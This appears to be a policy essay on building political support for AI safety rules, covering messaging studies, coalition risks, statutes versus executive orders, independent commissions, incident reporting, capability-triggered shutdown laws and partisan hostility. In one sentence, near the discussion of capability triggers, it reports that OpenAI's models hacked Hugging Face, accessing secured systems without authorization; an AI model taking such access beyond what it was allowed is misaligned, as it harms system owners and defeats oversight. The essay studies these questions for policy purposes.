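Advocates of a mass movement think the public has to get involved because companies will win any contest that gets little public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages might get people involved. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

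Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last among most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it would produce a winner even if none of them moved anyone to act. The study didn't record whether people signed a petition or called a legislator. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Several members of the research team work in campaigning or communications, so they have a professional interest in public campaigns.

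In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed competing political narratives about AI and automation to some of their 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy, then measured action by giving respondents the chance to sign real petitions. The narratives moved opinions on policy in the intended direction but made people less likely to take part. They also reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The experiment was about AI's economic effects, so warnings about dangerous models might work differently. But it suggests that a party's arguments can persuade people while making them less likely to act.

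Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the wider case for a movement. For years, AI safety advocates relied on experts and private meetings. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that organized groups will shape the result. He wants safety advocates to join people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests working with unions, churches and No Kings, a protest movement against Trump.

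Such a coalition could easily drop the issue its founders care about most. A legislator could satisfy worried parents with age limits on chatbots, and worried workers with money for retraining, without requiring any testing of frontier models. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers studying superintelligence have little in common. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warned that advocates would be unable to control the political forces they mobilized.

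Some anger about AI is also dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's article suggests that a peaceful movement gives angry people an alternative to violence, and cites the climate movement, but that comparison doesn't test whether the claim holds for AI.

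A movement can succeed without passing its own bill if companies fear that bill enough to accept a milder one. Suppose a mild law would cost a company 3 units and a harsh law 10. The company should accept the mild law if it thinks the chance of a harsh one is above 30%, so campaigners who raise that estimate from 20% to 40% make a compromise worthwhile. But the company also has to believe that the mild law will end the threat. If campaigners promise to keep fighting for the harsh law afterwards, the company gains much less by accepting the mild one.

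### Siding with one party

An alliance with the Democrats would bring money and activists, but it depends on their winning often enough to pass AI laws and then protect them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. But Trump can veto it, and even a Democratic president in 2029 would probably need some Republican votes in the Senate.

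An advocate who expects dangerous systems before 2029 has little to gain in Washington from allying with the Democrats, who don't hold the presidency. The alliance could do more in the states, where Democratic governors and legislatures can act immediately. But it would also give Republican politicians a simple reason to oppose AI safety, as Biden's executive order apparently did.

### Statutes instead of orders

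Putting AI policy in a statute makes it more stable because a new president can't revoke a statute without Congress. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that Trump's executive orders on AI stayed in force after the midterm elections. However, a new president could revoke those orders alone.

The drawback of a statute is that it may stay the same while the technology changes. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale of strictness, where loss equals the squared distance from the best policy, suppose the best level is 3 in the first year and then rises, while a statute stays at 3. Presidents who govern by order keep up with the technology, but each misses the best level by two points in the direction their party prefers, which produces a loss of 4 a year.

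| Years | Total loss from orders | Total loss from statute, best level rises 1 point a year | Total loss from statute, best level rises 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 56 |

The statute does better than the orders for four years if change is slow, but does worse by the third year if change is fast. Congress could keep the advantages of a statute by updating it every year or two, but a divided Congress is unlikely to do so.

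An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the law. The early version of the FRONTIER Act that Kelley described used one for its three-year limit on state laws. But an expiry date on a safety rule helps the rule's opponents, who need only block its renewal. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until Congress passes a new one, and to let technical staff update the tests in the meantime. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework takes roughly the second approach, with enforceable safety standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop.

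### Independent bodies

If technical staff are to update the rules, Congress can shield the staff from elections by putting them under a commission whose members serve fixed, staggered terms. If five members served five-year terms and one left each year, a new president could not appoint a majority until the third year. That would give the commission time to collect evidence about the rules it inherited.

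The same delay is harmful if the old members are wrong, or if AI changes in a way they don't understand. The design also depends on presidents not removing members before their terms end. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law establishing it allowed removal only for specific reasons such as neglect of duty. Fixed terms offer little protection if courts don't enforce them. Congress can also underfund a commission, so a fee on large developers might make its funding steadier.

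### Confidential incident reports

Independent staff need to know what goes wrong inside AI companies, and aviation has a useful model for this. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports against the people who file them.

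A similar system for AI could give both parties the same facts to argue from. It would also adapt fairly easily to new technology, because companies could report kinds of failure that no legislator had thought of. A new president would have little to gain by abolishing it.

House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. That would inform legislators quickly, but companies will probably disclose as little as they can if they expect their reports to be used as evidence at a hostile hearing. Keeping the reports confidential might encourage companies to disclose more, but the public couldn't see whether anyone acted on a warning. A workable compromise would keep near misses confidential and publish incidents that harmed people outside the company.

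### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators could also agree now on measures that take effect only when a model reaches a defined capability or causes a defined kind of incident. Neither party yet knows which company will be involved or who will be president, so neither knows whom the rule will hurt. If one of those conditions is met, the government can act without waiting for new legislation during a crisis.

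Some current bills come close to this. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. But both bills leave the decision to a political appointee, so two administrations could apply the same law in opposite ways.

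The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues for a more objective threshold, warning that a president could use a vague one to punish companies he disliked. It cites a draft in which Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The institute also wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge, though it accepts that such safeguards could slow the response to an emergency.

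A trigger based on actual deaths or damage is easy to verify but comes too late for the first victims. A capability trigger can come earlier, but it depends on imperfect tests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. A party that opposes the rule will soon have many false alarms to cite against it.

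A second, independent test of the flagged models would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 16 dangerous models and only two or three safe ones would fail both. Evaluators embedded in the companies could run one of the tests. Failing the first test could then require only extra security and a delay, and failing the second could halt the release.

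Capability triggers also go out of date. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to access secured systems without authorization, which OpenAI's models arguably showed when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A threshold that legislators meant for future systems may cover existing ones by the time the law passes. The law could let technical staff revise the tests, but this would also let them weaken the trigger.

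### Reducing partisan dislike

Less hostility between the parties' supporters could in theory make all of these plans easier. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 ways of reducing this hostility among 32,059 Americans. Academics and practitioners designed the treatments, which took a few minutes to complete online. Most reduced dislike of the other party's supporters, the best by about ten points on a 100-point scale. The most effective showed participants likable people with different political views or stressed an identity that both sides share.

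Ten points is a large effect for a short treatment, about a third of the fall in the average partisan's rating of the other party between the late 1970s and 2020. But the effects had weakened when the researchers surveyed people again about two weeks later. Erik Santoro and David Broockman found a similar decline in 2022, when they paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Talking about a perfect day made people much warmer toward the other side, but the effect had largely disappeared three months later.

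Even a lasting change in how people feel about the other party might not affect policy. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood ran five experiments with about 12,000 Americans. In some, people learned that a supporter of the other party had treated them generously or selfishly in a game with money. This changed how much they disliked the other party, but it had no detectable effect on their support for democratic norms or bipartisanship, or on how readily they adopted their own party's policy positions.

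The result on party positions matters most for AI. If people still follow their own party's leaders on policy when they dislike the other party less, reducing that dislike won't stop AI from becoming a partisan issue. But the experiments changed feelings only briefly, so they can't show what would happen in a country where hostility stayed low for years.

In the megastudy, correcting false beliefs about the other side was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. A similar correction might work for AI, because majorities of both parties want more regulation and many people may not know that the other side agrees. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample about this agreement, then ask everyone whether their representative should vote for an AI bill from the other party. They would need to ask again months later, after party leaders had taken positions on the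 bill.
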